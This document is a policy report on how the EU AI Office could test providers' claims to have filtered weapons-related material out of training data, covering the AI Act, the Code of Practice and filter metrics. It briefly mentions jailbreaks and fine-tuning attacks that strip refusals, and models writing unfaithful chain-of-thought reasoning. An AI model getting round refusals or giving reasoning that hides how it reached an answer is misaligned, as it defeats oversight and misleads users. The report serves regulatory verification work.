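# How the EU AI Office can check claims about filtered training data

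## Filtering claims and the EU rules that cover them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, includes rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

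Some providers say they removed dangerous material from their models' training data. A provider might tell the AI Office, for example, that it removed weapons-related biology from its pretraining data. The Office would not have seen the filtering, and the provider holds the data, the filter and the records. EU law lets the Commission demand documents and examine the model itself. Whether the Office can verify the claim therefore depends on how far those powers reach and how much anyone can learn from the model and the data.

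### Pretraining and filtering

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer collects a very large body of text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and has the model predict each next fragment of a word from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions more accurate. The model gradually learns grammar, facts and skills. If the text contains a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, the model may learn that too. Later, smaller stages of training turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

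Filtering means removing chosen material from training data before the model learns from it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a data audit in which developers search the data before training for information that could strengthen dangerous capabilities, such as instructions for building weapons. Pretraining datasets are too large for staff to read, so developers use software, either a list of suspect terms or a classifier, which is a smaller model that scores each document by how closely it resembles the unwanted material. The developer then removes documents that score above a cutoff. A strict cutoff also removes a lot of harmless biology, while a lenient one lets hazardous documents through. Providers also filter the inputs and outputs of finished models, which can block an answer but leaves the model's knowledge in place. A filtering claim is a provider's statement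 about what material it filtered from the training data, how well the filtering worked, and how it affected the model.

The main reason to filter is that most safeguards against misuse act on a model that already has the knowledge. A provider can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but users find jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals, and anyone who can train the model further may be able to remove them. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to extract by either method. This matters most for a provider that publishes its model's parameters for download, because it cannot monitor or recall the copies. Filtering can also help a provider justify a release to the regulator. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to releasing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and a filter can form part of that argument. Such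 a provider gains if the Office believes its claim about the filter, but it can also make a false claim in good faith, since developers can easily overestimate their own filters.

People outside the company can see very little of this. A model's parameters contain no readable list of its training documents, so even a freely downloadable model does not reveal what its developer left out. Questioning the model gives ambiguous results. If it cannot explain a technique in virology, the material may have been missing from its training data, it may have been trained to refuse, or it may simply be bad at virology. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary does not record what was filtered out. The safety reports that go to the AI Office are also mostly closed to the public. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown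 University, criticised the Code because signatories need to publish summaries of those reports only under limited conditions. The Office is therefore almost the only body in the EU that can test the claim, apart from outside evaluators whom a provider may bring in.

### Three grades of check

The Office can take the provider's word for a filtering claim, check the claim for consistency, or verify it. These approaches differ in where the evidence comes from.

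Taking the provider's word means recording the claim as the provider made it. This has some use because it commits the provider to a statement that officials can return to later, but that statement is still the only evidence.

A consistency check tests a provider's statements against each other and against public facts. For example, a safety report might describe the removal of all papers on a certain family of viruses, while the technical file on the same model lists a complete archive of biomedical papers as a source and mentions no filter. The mismatch would give the Office a reason to ask more questions. A false account would pass this check if the provider had kept its documents consistent. An honest account based on a faulty measurement would also pass.

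Verification means confirming a claim with evidence that the provider did not select or control. Officials are verifying a claim if they draw documents at random from the model's training data and have biologists read them, but not if they read fifty documents that the provider picked, even if those documents are genuine. Likewise, a test of the model that the Office designs and runs provides independent evidence, while a score that the provider reports does not. Even an independent test may verify only part of a claim, because a model's lack of knowledge about a subject does not establish that filtering caused it.

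### Two tiers of duty

The Act places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of the most capable models. In its published answers about these rules, the European Commission says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats the figure as an indication and allows for exceptions in both directions.

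Article 53 contains the basic duties, of which technical documentation matters most for filtering. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, the provider must keep a file on the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and give it to the AI Office on request. The file covers the training data, according to the Commission's answers. Providers must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content.

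Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping a technical file if the model's parameters are public and its licence meets certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. A small open-source developer could therefore announce that it had filtered its data without having to keep a file on the model for the Office.

A model with systemic risk is one capable enough that its provider has extra duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission decides. Filtering out one subject doesn't change the amount of computation,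 so the same presumption applies to a provider that carefully filters biology data.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the text of the extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", and they must report serious incidents. The Commission's answers add cybersecurity to the list. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the evaluations should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market, and either the provider's own staff or independent outsiders may do the testing. Filtering falls under the duty to mitigate.

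### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the Code of Practice explains how providers can meet them. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model, and the Office is most likely to receive a filtering claim in that report.

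The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has committed to Model Reports but must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, having announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

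In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable and cuts paperwork. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

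Signing the Code does not oblige regulators to assume that a provider complies with the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts CSET, which wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers one. In the copy of the Code that Zacherl (2025) provides on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*, the opening objectives also state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Office therefore need not accept a filtering claim just because a signatory made it in the proper form.

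A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does. It must show compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means" and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission then assesses its argument. It has not promised to submit a Model Report. If the provider filtered its data, the Office might learn this from its technical documentation, its case for compliance, or its answer to a direct question.

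### When the rules apply

Chapter V of the Act, which contains Articles 53 and 55, has applied since 2 August 2025. Articles 91 and 92, under which the Commission can request information and evaluate a model, and Article 101, on fines for model providers, follow the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Providers therefore had duties for a year that the Commission could not enforce, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period for working with the Office. The July 2026 amendment left these dates in place, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the relevant articles as amended.

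The last date is 2 August 2027, by which providers must bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to all four models that CSET named in July 2025 as examples of systemic risk (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). If a provider made a filtering claim about a model of that generation, the full documentation behind it may not be due until August 2027.

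The amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) pointed out when the amendment entered into force on 27 July. It does not change Articles 53, 55, 91, 92 or 101. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category of uses in sensitive areas and regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

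### No duty to filter

No EU rule requires a provider to filter hazardous knowledge out of its training data. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but lets them choose the method. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but they choose how to address the risks they find. They commit to safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks.

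The Code lists filtering as one of eight example mitigations, alongside measures such as refusal training and staged access. Its example of what to filter out is "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", not information about weapons. These traces are written reasoning that does not match how a model reached its answer, and a developer might remove them so that the model does not learn to write such reasoning. The July 2026 amendment also mentions "data cleaning", but only as one possible safeguard against AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material.

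A filtering claim therefore exists only where a provider chose to filter. A provider that left its data unfiltered and relied on other safeguards has broken no rule by doing so, and its silence about filtering does not suggest that it is hiding anything. EU law also doesn't list the biological material a filter must remove or set a minimum share it must catch, so the Office has to check a claim against the provider's own description of what it removed and how well, and a vague description leaves little to check.

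## What the AI Office receives and what it must ask for

The AI Office can find a provider's account of its filtering in several documents. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter send the Office Model Reports. They also keep fuller descriptions of their safeguards, which they provide on request. Other providers, except the open-source developers whom the Act exempts, keep technical documentation that they also provide on request. All providers publish a summary of their training content.

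Before the Model Report, signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* send the Office a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing the risks of their models. The company must approve the plan at least two weeks before a model reaches the market and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The plan sorts risks into tiers, mainly by model capability, and describes at a high level which mitigations the company would need at each tier. A company that intends to filter biology data once its models reach a certain tier could say so in the plan. Officials could then look for the filter in its later reports, but the plan contains no evidence of how a filter performed.

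### What the Model Report contains

Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter requires "a high-level description" of the model and of how the company developed it, including the training method and data. A page that lists web text, licensed books and computer code might satisfy this. The company must also describe how the method and data differ from those of its other models on the market. This comparison is more useful to officials, since a company that began filtering with its newest model should report that change to its training data.

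Measure 7.3 covers filtering more directly. The company must describe all the safety mitigations it implemented, explain how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. That standard requires mitigations to withstand attack, taking into account how the company releases the model. The obvious attack on a filter is to fine-tune the finished model on the kind of material the filter removed. A company that offers a model only through its own service can refuse to let customers do this, but one that publishes the parameters has to explain why the filter would still help against people who can train their own copies.

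The chapter does not specify how precisely a company must state the limitations. Its one example is about a different technique, training a model on examples of bad behaviour, which can make later cases harder to spot. A candid account of a filter would include estimates of how many hazardous documents slipped through and how much harmless biology material the filter removed. But nothing in Measure 7.3 clearly forbids a company from writing only that its classifier probably missed some documents. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail to fit their capacity.

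The duty covers only mitigations that a company adopted for safety. If a company dropped an archive of biomedical papers because the scanned text was poor, it may also have removed hazardous documents, but it does not have to list this as a mitigation.

### The evidence that comes with the report

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must also contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, which is the work of bringing out the most a model can do. An appendix requires broader and deeper testing of a mitigation, including under attack, the more the company's argument for release depends on it. A company that calls its model safe to publish because the model never learned virology must therefore give the Office substantial results on virology. It can give much less if the filter is a minor addition to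 refusals and monitoring.

These results show what the model can do after filtering, but not how much the filter changed that. Measure 7.3 does require the company to compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks when the model is fully elicited. This comparison is informative for refusal training, because testers can fine-tune the refusals away and see what the model already knew. They cannot remove the effect of a filter this way, because it was applied before the model was trained. To measure that effect directly, the company would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which the Code does not require.

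For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as test questions with the model's answers. If the Office later asks for more, the company must supply a "sufficiently large number". Five samples let a biologist see what kind of question the company used and whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer, but they are too few to check the scores. If the company's automatic grader marked a tenth of the answers wrongly, the chance that five random samples would include at least one error is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With fifty samples it is above 99%, so the follow-up request matters more than the original five. Even then, the samples don't fully verify the company's claims, because the company draws them itself from tests it chose.

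Under Measure 7.4, the Office also receives any available reports from independent external evaluators, meaning people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company picks the evaluators and must explain its choice. The chapter entitles evaluators to the information they need, including "relevant training data" where appropriate. An outside biologist could in principle see part of the training data this way, and the company must describe to the Office what access it gave. But the company can decide that a question-and-answer test does not require access to the data.

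### Descriptions that arrive after release

Companies must give the Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact it only where national security laws require them to. The chapter does not require the Office's approval before release, so a company can submit the report on the day it releases the model.

Measure 7.7 also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay, with only the information listed in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.2 covers the justification for release: why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it applied and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as new training techniques.

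Measure 7.1 covers the description of the training data, and Measure 7.3 covers the descriptions of mitigations and test results. The company can delay all of these, so the Office may not read how a filter worked until three weeks after the public began using the model. The Office would probably learn sooner that the filter existed if the company relied on it heavily, because a detailed justification could hardly leave it out. Officials would then have the company's conclusion but not the material they need to question it.

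The delay matters most when a company publishes a model's parameters, because the company cannot recall copies downloaded before any official has read how the filter worked.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in consultations on the Code, objects in its document *GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code "does not require model-specific reporting before deployment". That is too strong, because signatories commit to creating the Model Report before a model goes on the market, as ALLAI notes elsewhere in the document. The delay clause gives the complaint some basis, since a company in good standing can release a model when the Office has only its justification for the delay.

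### Updates and "similarly safe" models

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for release. The chapter's examples include serious incidents, further training that changes what the model can do, and developments suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. Suppose a company discovers after release that the classifier skipped documents in several languages. If the justification depended on the filter, the company has to update the report. If it depended mainly on refusals and monitoring, the company might conclude that the justification still holds and leave the discovery out until the next scheduled update.

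The chapter requires the company to finish such an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, but sets no fixed deadline. Once the company has approved the update, it has five business days to give the Office access, and it can again use the 15-day delay. If an incident has already occurred, the company must also send the Office a separate report, which must eventually include an analysis of the cause and any mitigation that failed.

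For its most capable models, a company also provides an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Each update includes a changelog, so officials can compare successive descriptions of a filter and question any unexplained change.

The Model Report also covers mitigations the company plans for future models. A filtering claim may be most useful here, because filtering happens before pretraining. If the Office learns about a planned filter early enough, it can ask the company to keep records, and perhaps the removed documents, that might otherwise be lost.

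The chapter sets lighter requirements for a model that a company classes as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk. The company does this by comparing the model with an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no difference between the models, including in their mitigations, that would materially increase the risk.

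A company with such a model must still send a Model Report and justify the classification. However, it need not appoint external evaluators for that risk, and if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. ALLAI objects that even models with similar architectures can pose different risks, depending on who uses them and how.

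If filtering lowers a model's scores on biology tests, the company may class the model as similarly safe to a reference model for biological risk and do without outside evaluators in that area. The Office could therefore receive a strong filtering claim with no independent test of the model's biological knowledge. The Office may also know little about the reference model, because any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a Model Report. The company must have sufficient information about the reference model, and there must be no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable.

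### Papers the Office must request

Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to keep "a detailed description" of their safety mitigations, which the Office can request. The Model Report only has to include "a description", so an official who finds its account of a filter thin can ask for the detailed one. Signatories must keep this file for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk mitigation and their reasons for choosing particular methods. How strict to make a filter could well count as a key decision.

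Companies do not have to compile that second set of information until the Office asks for it. An account that staff write for the regulator two years after a decision is weaker evidence than a memo from the week it was made. It would help if officials asked for the original records rather than a new summary.

Article 53's technical documentation requirement also binds providers that never signed the Code. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents, which include the type and provenance of the training data and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". Providers must also document how they obtained and selected the data, what measures they took to detect unsuitable sources, and why they made their key design choices. The annex does not limit filtering to any kind of content, so on a plain reading the documentation should cover a filter for weapons-related biology.

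Annex XI does not specify how much detail a provider must give about its filter. The documentation should be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which supports asking providers of the most capable models for a fuller account. The additional list for models with systemic risk covers evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing, system architecture, and changes to the model such as fine-tuning, but it adds nothing about data.

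The Commission could change this without new legislation. Article 53, in the version on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, empowers it to amend Annex XI as technology develops. Another paragraph allows it to set measurement methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable", but mentions computing power and energy use in particular. The Commission has also said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which offers another chance to add detail on filtering.

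### Whether the form covers hazardous content

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can complete to meet the Annex XI requirements. They may use another format, but they must document at least the information in the Form. Five of its fields are for written descriptions of the training data and its preparation, with recommended lengths totaling 1,400 words.

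| Field in the Form | Recommended length | Examples given | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | Annotation, generation of synthetic data | AI Office, national authorities |
| Scope and main characteristics | 200 words | Healthcare, science, law | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | Removing advertisements, preparing text for training | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
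| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | 400 words | Illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, unlawfully processed personal data | AI Office, national authorities |
| Measures to detect identifiable biases | 200 words | None | AI Office, national authorities |

The curation field concerns data quality. It calls for a "general description" of processing, and its example of filtering is the removal of advertisements rather than hazardous material. The field on unsuitable sources is more relevant to safety, but its examples are illegal material and material that invades privacy. Scientific papers that could help someone build a weapon usually fit neither example, because they are lawful and contain no private information.

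A provider could still describe a biology filter there, because the field covers methods for finding sources that are unsuitable given the model's intended uses, and its list of examples is open ("including but not limited to"). Another provider might put the same filter under curation, and a third might mention it only in its Model Report as a safety mitigation. An official who finds no biology filter in the Form therefore cannot conclude that the provider had none. Even a full 300 words on curation would leave little room for the filter, because that field also has to cover every other step of data preparation.

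The safety chapter has a similar gap. It mentions reviewing training data to gather information about risks and checking it to protect against sabotage, but both passages address tampering, where someone plants bad data to corrupt a model. The preamble comes closest to addressing hazardous knowledge when it encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A narrow data filter would fit that description, although the preamble does not mention filtering.

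Under the Form, providers should give the curation description proactively to companies that build products on their model, but to the Office only on request. The Act's own list of information for these companies, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also includes "curation methodologies". A business customer might therefore read about a provider's filter before the regulator does. Officials could obtain the customer's copy and compare it with their own as a simple consistency check.

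### Confidentiality

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires anyone involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. The safety chapter's preamble confirms that this covers what signatories send under the chapter, including Model Reports. Descriptions of filtering need this protection because providers treat their data preparation methods as commercially valuable, and because a precise account of what a filter misses could help someone exploit the gaps.

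National authorities can obtain items from the Form through the AI Office when they need them to supervise AI systems built on the model. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, drawing on the unique information it will receive from providers. If a regulator outside the EU shared its own description of the same filter, the Office could also compare that description with the one it received.

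Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Providers must keep their documentation for 10 years, but the Office may have to delete its copy sooner. If the Office deletes a filtering description after closing a file, it would have to rely on the provider's copy if a question came up later. Continuing supervision of a model probably justifies keeping the description, though the article does not define when the need ends.

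Authorities are also limited to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A writer on Oxford Law Blogs argued in 2025 that this test favours companies, because the Act does not define it and a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. This was a prediction about how the rule would work, made a year before the Commission could use its enforcement powers.

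The Act's wording gives providers less room to withhold information than the post suggests. Article 53 requires the Office to treat documentation confidentially, "including trade secrets", which implies that providers will hand such secrets over. The strict necessity test also applies to requests, and signatories send their Model Reports without being asked. The test could matter more when an official already has a 300-word description of a filter and asks for detailed figures. The provider might then argue that the Office does not strictly need them, and the Office would have to explain why a general description is not enough to assess the risk.

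### The public summary

The summary of training content is the only document on training data that every provider must publish, including open-source developers who need not keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must use it. Providers publish the summary on their website, and alongside the model wherever they distribute it, no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. If they later train the model on new data that affects the summary, they update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

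In the template's section on removing illegal content, providers describe in general terms the measures they took to keep such content out of the training data, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers. A provider would use the same tools to filter out hazardous biology, but the section covers only content that is illegal under EU law. The Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. The section could cover a terrorist group's bomb-making manual but normally would not cover a published virology paper.

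A provider that filtered out lawful biology data can mention this in an optional box for other information about data processing, although that box is for measures that affect people's rights under EU law, such as copyright and data protection. A summary that does not mention a biology filter is therefore consistent with a confidential claim that the provider used one. If a summary mentions classifiers, that does not confirm the claim, since they may have searched only for illegal images.

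Other parts of the summary are more useful for checking consistency. Providers must name each large public dataset they used and, if they used only part of it, describe how they selected that part. A public text dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public text used in training. Providers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. If a provider told the Office that it had excluded a biology archive entirely, but the archive's domain was on the list, officials could point to a clear contradiction. The list would not help if the provider claimed to have removed only some of the archive's papers.

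The summary also covers synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model generated for training. This text could reintroduce hazardous knowledge if the other model was trained on unfiltered data. Providers must name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate such data and link to that model's summary if one exists. An official could then ask whether the provider also filtered the generated text.

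The summary's figures are too coarse to reveal a filter. For text, providers choose among three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A provider could remove 99% of its data and stay within that range. The summary also gives sizes only after processing, so officials cannot use it to calculate how much data the provider removed.

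The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. According to its notice, the template keeps confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and the Office will supervise the summary without checking whether a provider used specific content for training. That restriction applies to the duty to publish a summary. The notice does not extend it to Article 55, under which the Office may have to judge whether a filter adequately reduces a systemic risk.

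### What no document requires

The documents differ in whether the Office has to ask for them and in what evidence comes with them.

| Document | Content that covers filtering | Sent or on request | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | High-level account of mitigations needed at each risk tier | Sent within five business days of approval | None on a particular filter |
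| Interim report | Any mention needed to justify release | Sent without delay if the company postpones the full report | None specified on the filter |
| Model Report | High-level account of training data; all safety mitigations and their limitations | Sent by market launch or up to 15 business days later | Test results, at least five random samples per relevant evaluation, any available external reports |
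| Measure 10.1 file | Detailed description of safety mitigations; key decisions | On request | Detailed evaluation results |
| Annex XI documentation | Curation methods, including filtering | On request | Evaluation results for the model |
| Public summary | Measures against illegal content; other filtering optional | Published by market launch | None |

All the evidence in the right-hand column concerns the finished model. None of these documents has to include the filter's code. The Form has a field for data processing code, but providers fill it in only if they already make such code available to others. The safety chapter mentions giving the Office evaluation code as one way to show that test results are reproducible, which would cover the software that ran a biology test but not the software that filtered the data.

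The texts also do not require providers to disclose the cutoff score above which a classifier removed a document, or a keyword filter's list of terms. A detailed description under Measure 10.1 ought to include both, since an official can hardly understand a filter without knowing how strict it was. But a provider could argue that it had described the method in detail without giving them.

Error rates, such as the share of hazardous documents that a filter missed, are also absent. The duty to state limitations in the Model Report comes closest to covering them. The safety chapter requires companies to test how well their mitigations work, but by evaluating the model. Officials cannot tell from a low score on a virology test how many virology papers remained in the data.

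No document has to include the training data itself. Annex XI requires information about the data, and the public summary lists only its main sources. External evaluators may receive relevant parts of the training data under the Code, but neither they nor the company has to pass those parts to the Office with the Model Report.

The AI Office also does not receive the removed documents, which would show most directly what a filter caught. The random samples in a Model Report come from tests of the model, not from the discarded material. The 10-year retention rules apply to documentation, so a provider can, without breaching them, delete the discarded text as soon as training ends, and it may be gone before an official asks to see it.

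## Breaking a filtering claim into parts that can be tested

Providers often describe their filtering publicly in a single sentence. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's text data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model's safety document, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", a phrase Anthropic also uses for another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

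An official who found a sentence like these in a confidential file could not test it, because no finding would contradict it. If the official later learned that the training data contained a thousand papers on making viruses more transmissible, the provider could answer, perhaps truthfully, that its filter targeted chemical weapons, that the filter ran on a different dataset, or that every filter misses something.

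"We filtered hazardous data" becomes testable once the provider commits itself on six points:

1. what material counted as hazardous
2. which data the filter covered
3. which filter ran, and at what cutoff
4. the filter's recall and its rate of wrong removals
5. the residual rate
6. the effect on the model

Each point needs its own supporting record, and a provider can be accurate on any of them and still mislead.

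### What counted as hazardous

The AI Office should ask for the written policy that staff or a classifier used to decide what to flag, with the dates on which each version applied. Chen, Tucker and colleagues call such a policy a "constitution" in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), which reports an experiment at Anthropic. Their constitution covered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

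Without the policy, a reader may assume a wider definition than the provider used. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a model released for download in November 2026, Reflection AI claims to have filtered harmful content before pretraining. The report lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content as the filtered material, and leaves detection "for individual harms" to future work. A reader worried about weapons could easily be reassured by this filter, even though it did not look for weapons material. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* likewise mentions "safety filtering" and gives pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples.

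A definition that mentions weapons can still be too narrow. A policy might list dangerous pathogens by name but omit general laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. The filter could then follow the policy perfectly and still leave those methods in the data.

### Which data the filter covered

A provider can support a statement about coverage with an inventory of every dataset it used, at every stage of training, and logs showing when the filter ran on each. The inventory should include web pages, licensed archives, text that other models generated, and users' conversations.

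A provider can truthfully say it filtered its data even if the filter ran on only one source. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions safety filtering for crawled pages and public datasets. Its sections on private datasets, user data and synthetic data don't mention safety filtering, although the user data section does mention filtering to reduce personal information. The summary's general statement that text was "filtered for quality and safety" appears to cover all of these sources. An official would have to ask whether the same hazard filter ran on every source.

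The same question applies to later training stages. After pretraining, Reflection AI put Beam through a "midtraining" phase, with data that included a category for science and "other niche knowledge". A filtering claim limited to pretraining data would not cover that phase.

Companies can also overlook a source themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic corrected an earlier risk report in 2026 because it had not considered the platforms where it collects human feedback. The company raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Those filters applied to the use of models, but an inventory of training data can have the same kind of gap.

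### The filter and its cutoff

The records for the filter itself are the software version, its settings, and the log of the run that produced the final training data. The cutoff is meaningful only alongside the classifier that produced the scores. Chen and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.939 in their main result, but another classifier could score the same documents differently. Two providers with identical cutoffs might therefore remove very different amounts of text.

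A provider could also report a true score for a filter other than the one it ran on its training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting weapons information. The most accurate used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller model. They published the scores of both, but a provider could publish only the better one.

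Filters with several steps create a similar problem. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a pipeline that checked documents against a list of blocked terms and passed only those with two or more terms to a classifier. If a list like this passed on 90% of hazardous documents and the classifier caught 95% of those, the pipeline would catch 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), but the provider could still report 95% for its classifier.

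Some providers reuse a filter or a description of training data from an earlier model. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, in August 2025. According to its model card, OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the passage. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for information about training data. Reuse is reasonable, but a filter's earlier test results show how it performed on the earlier data.

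### Recall, wrong removals and the residual rate

Recall is the share of the targeted documents that a filter catches. Suppose 100,000 of a provider's documents are hazardous under its definition. A filter with a recall of 95% removes 95,000 of them and leaves 5,000. The residual rate, the share of the targeted documents left in the data, is 5%.

The provider could also describe the same 5,000 documents as one in every two million, or 0.00005% of the data. This figure is accurate but of little use to an official, because 99.999% of the documents were harmless before any filtering. A count of the hazardous documents is more useful if it comes with a description of their contents, since five thousand news stories about an anthrax scare matter less than fifty working laboratory protocols.

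The residual rate equals 100% minus recall only if the filter scanned all the data. Suppose 80,000 of the hazardous documents are in the web crawl and 20,000 are in a licensed journal archive, and the filter ran only on the crawl. At 95% recall, it removes 76,000. That leaves 4,000 in the crawl and all 20,000 in the archive, so the residual rate is 24%, even though the provider's statement that its filter has 95% recall is correct.

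High overall recall can also hide low recall on one topic. Suppose 90,000 of the hazardous documents concern well-known agents and 10,000 concern ways of enhancing pathogens. A filter that catches 98% of the first group and 68% of the second has an overall recall of 95%, but it misses 3,200 of the 10,000 documents on enhancement.

A classifier's performance can vary widely between categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used one classifier to sort AI security incidents into categories. Of the labels the classifier assigned, 93% were correct in the best category and 13% in the worst. These figures come from a different task than filtering training data and measure a different kind of error, but they are a good reason to ask a provider for results by topic and by language.

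Wrong removals are harmless documents that the filter discards, and providers can measure them in two ways. In the example, about 9.9999 billion documents are harmless. If the filter wrongly removes one in a thousand, it discards about 10 million of them along with the 95,000 hazardous ones. The provider could correctly report either that it lost 0.1% of its harmless documents or that about 99% of the documents it removed were harmless. The filter's precision, the share of removed documents that were hazardous, is just under 1% here.

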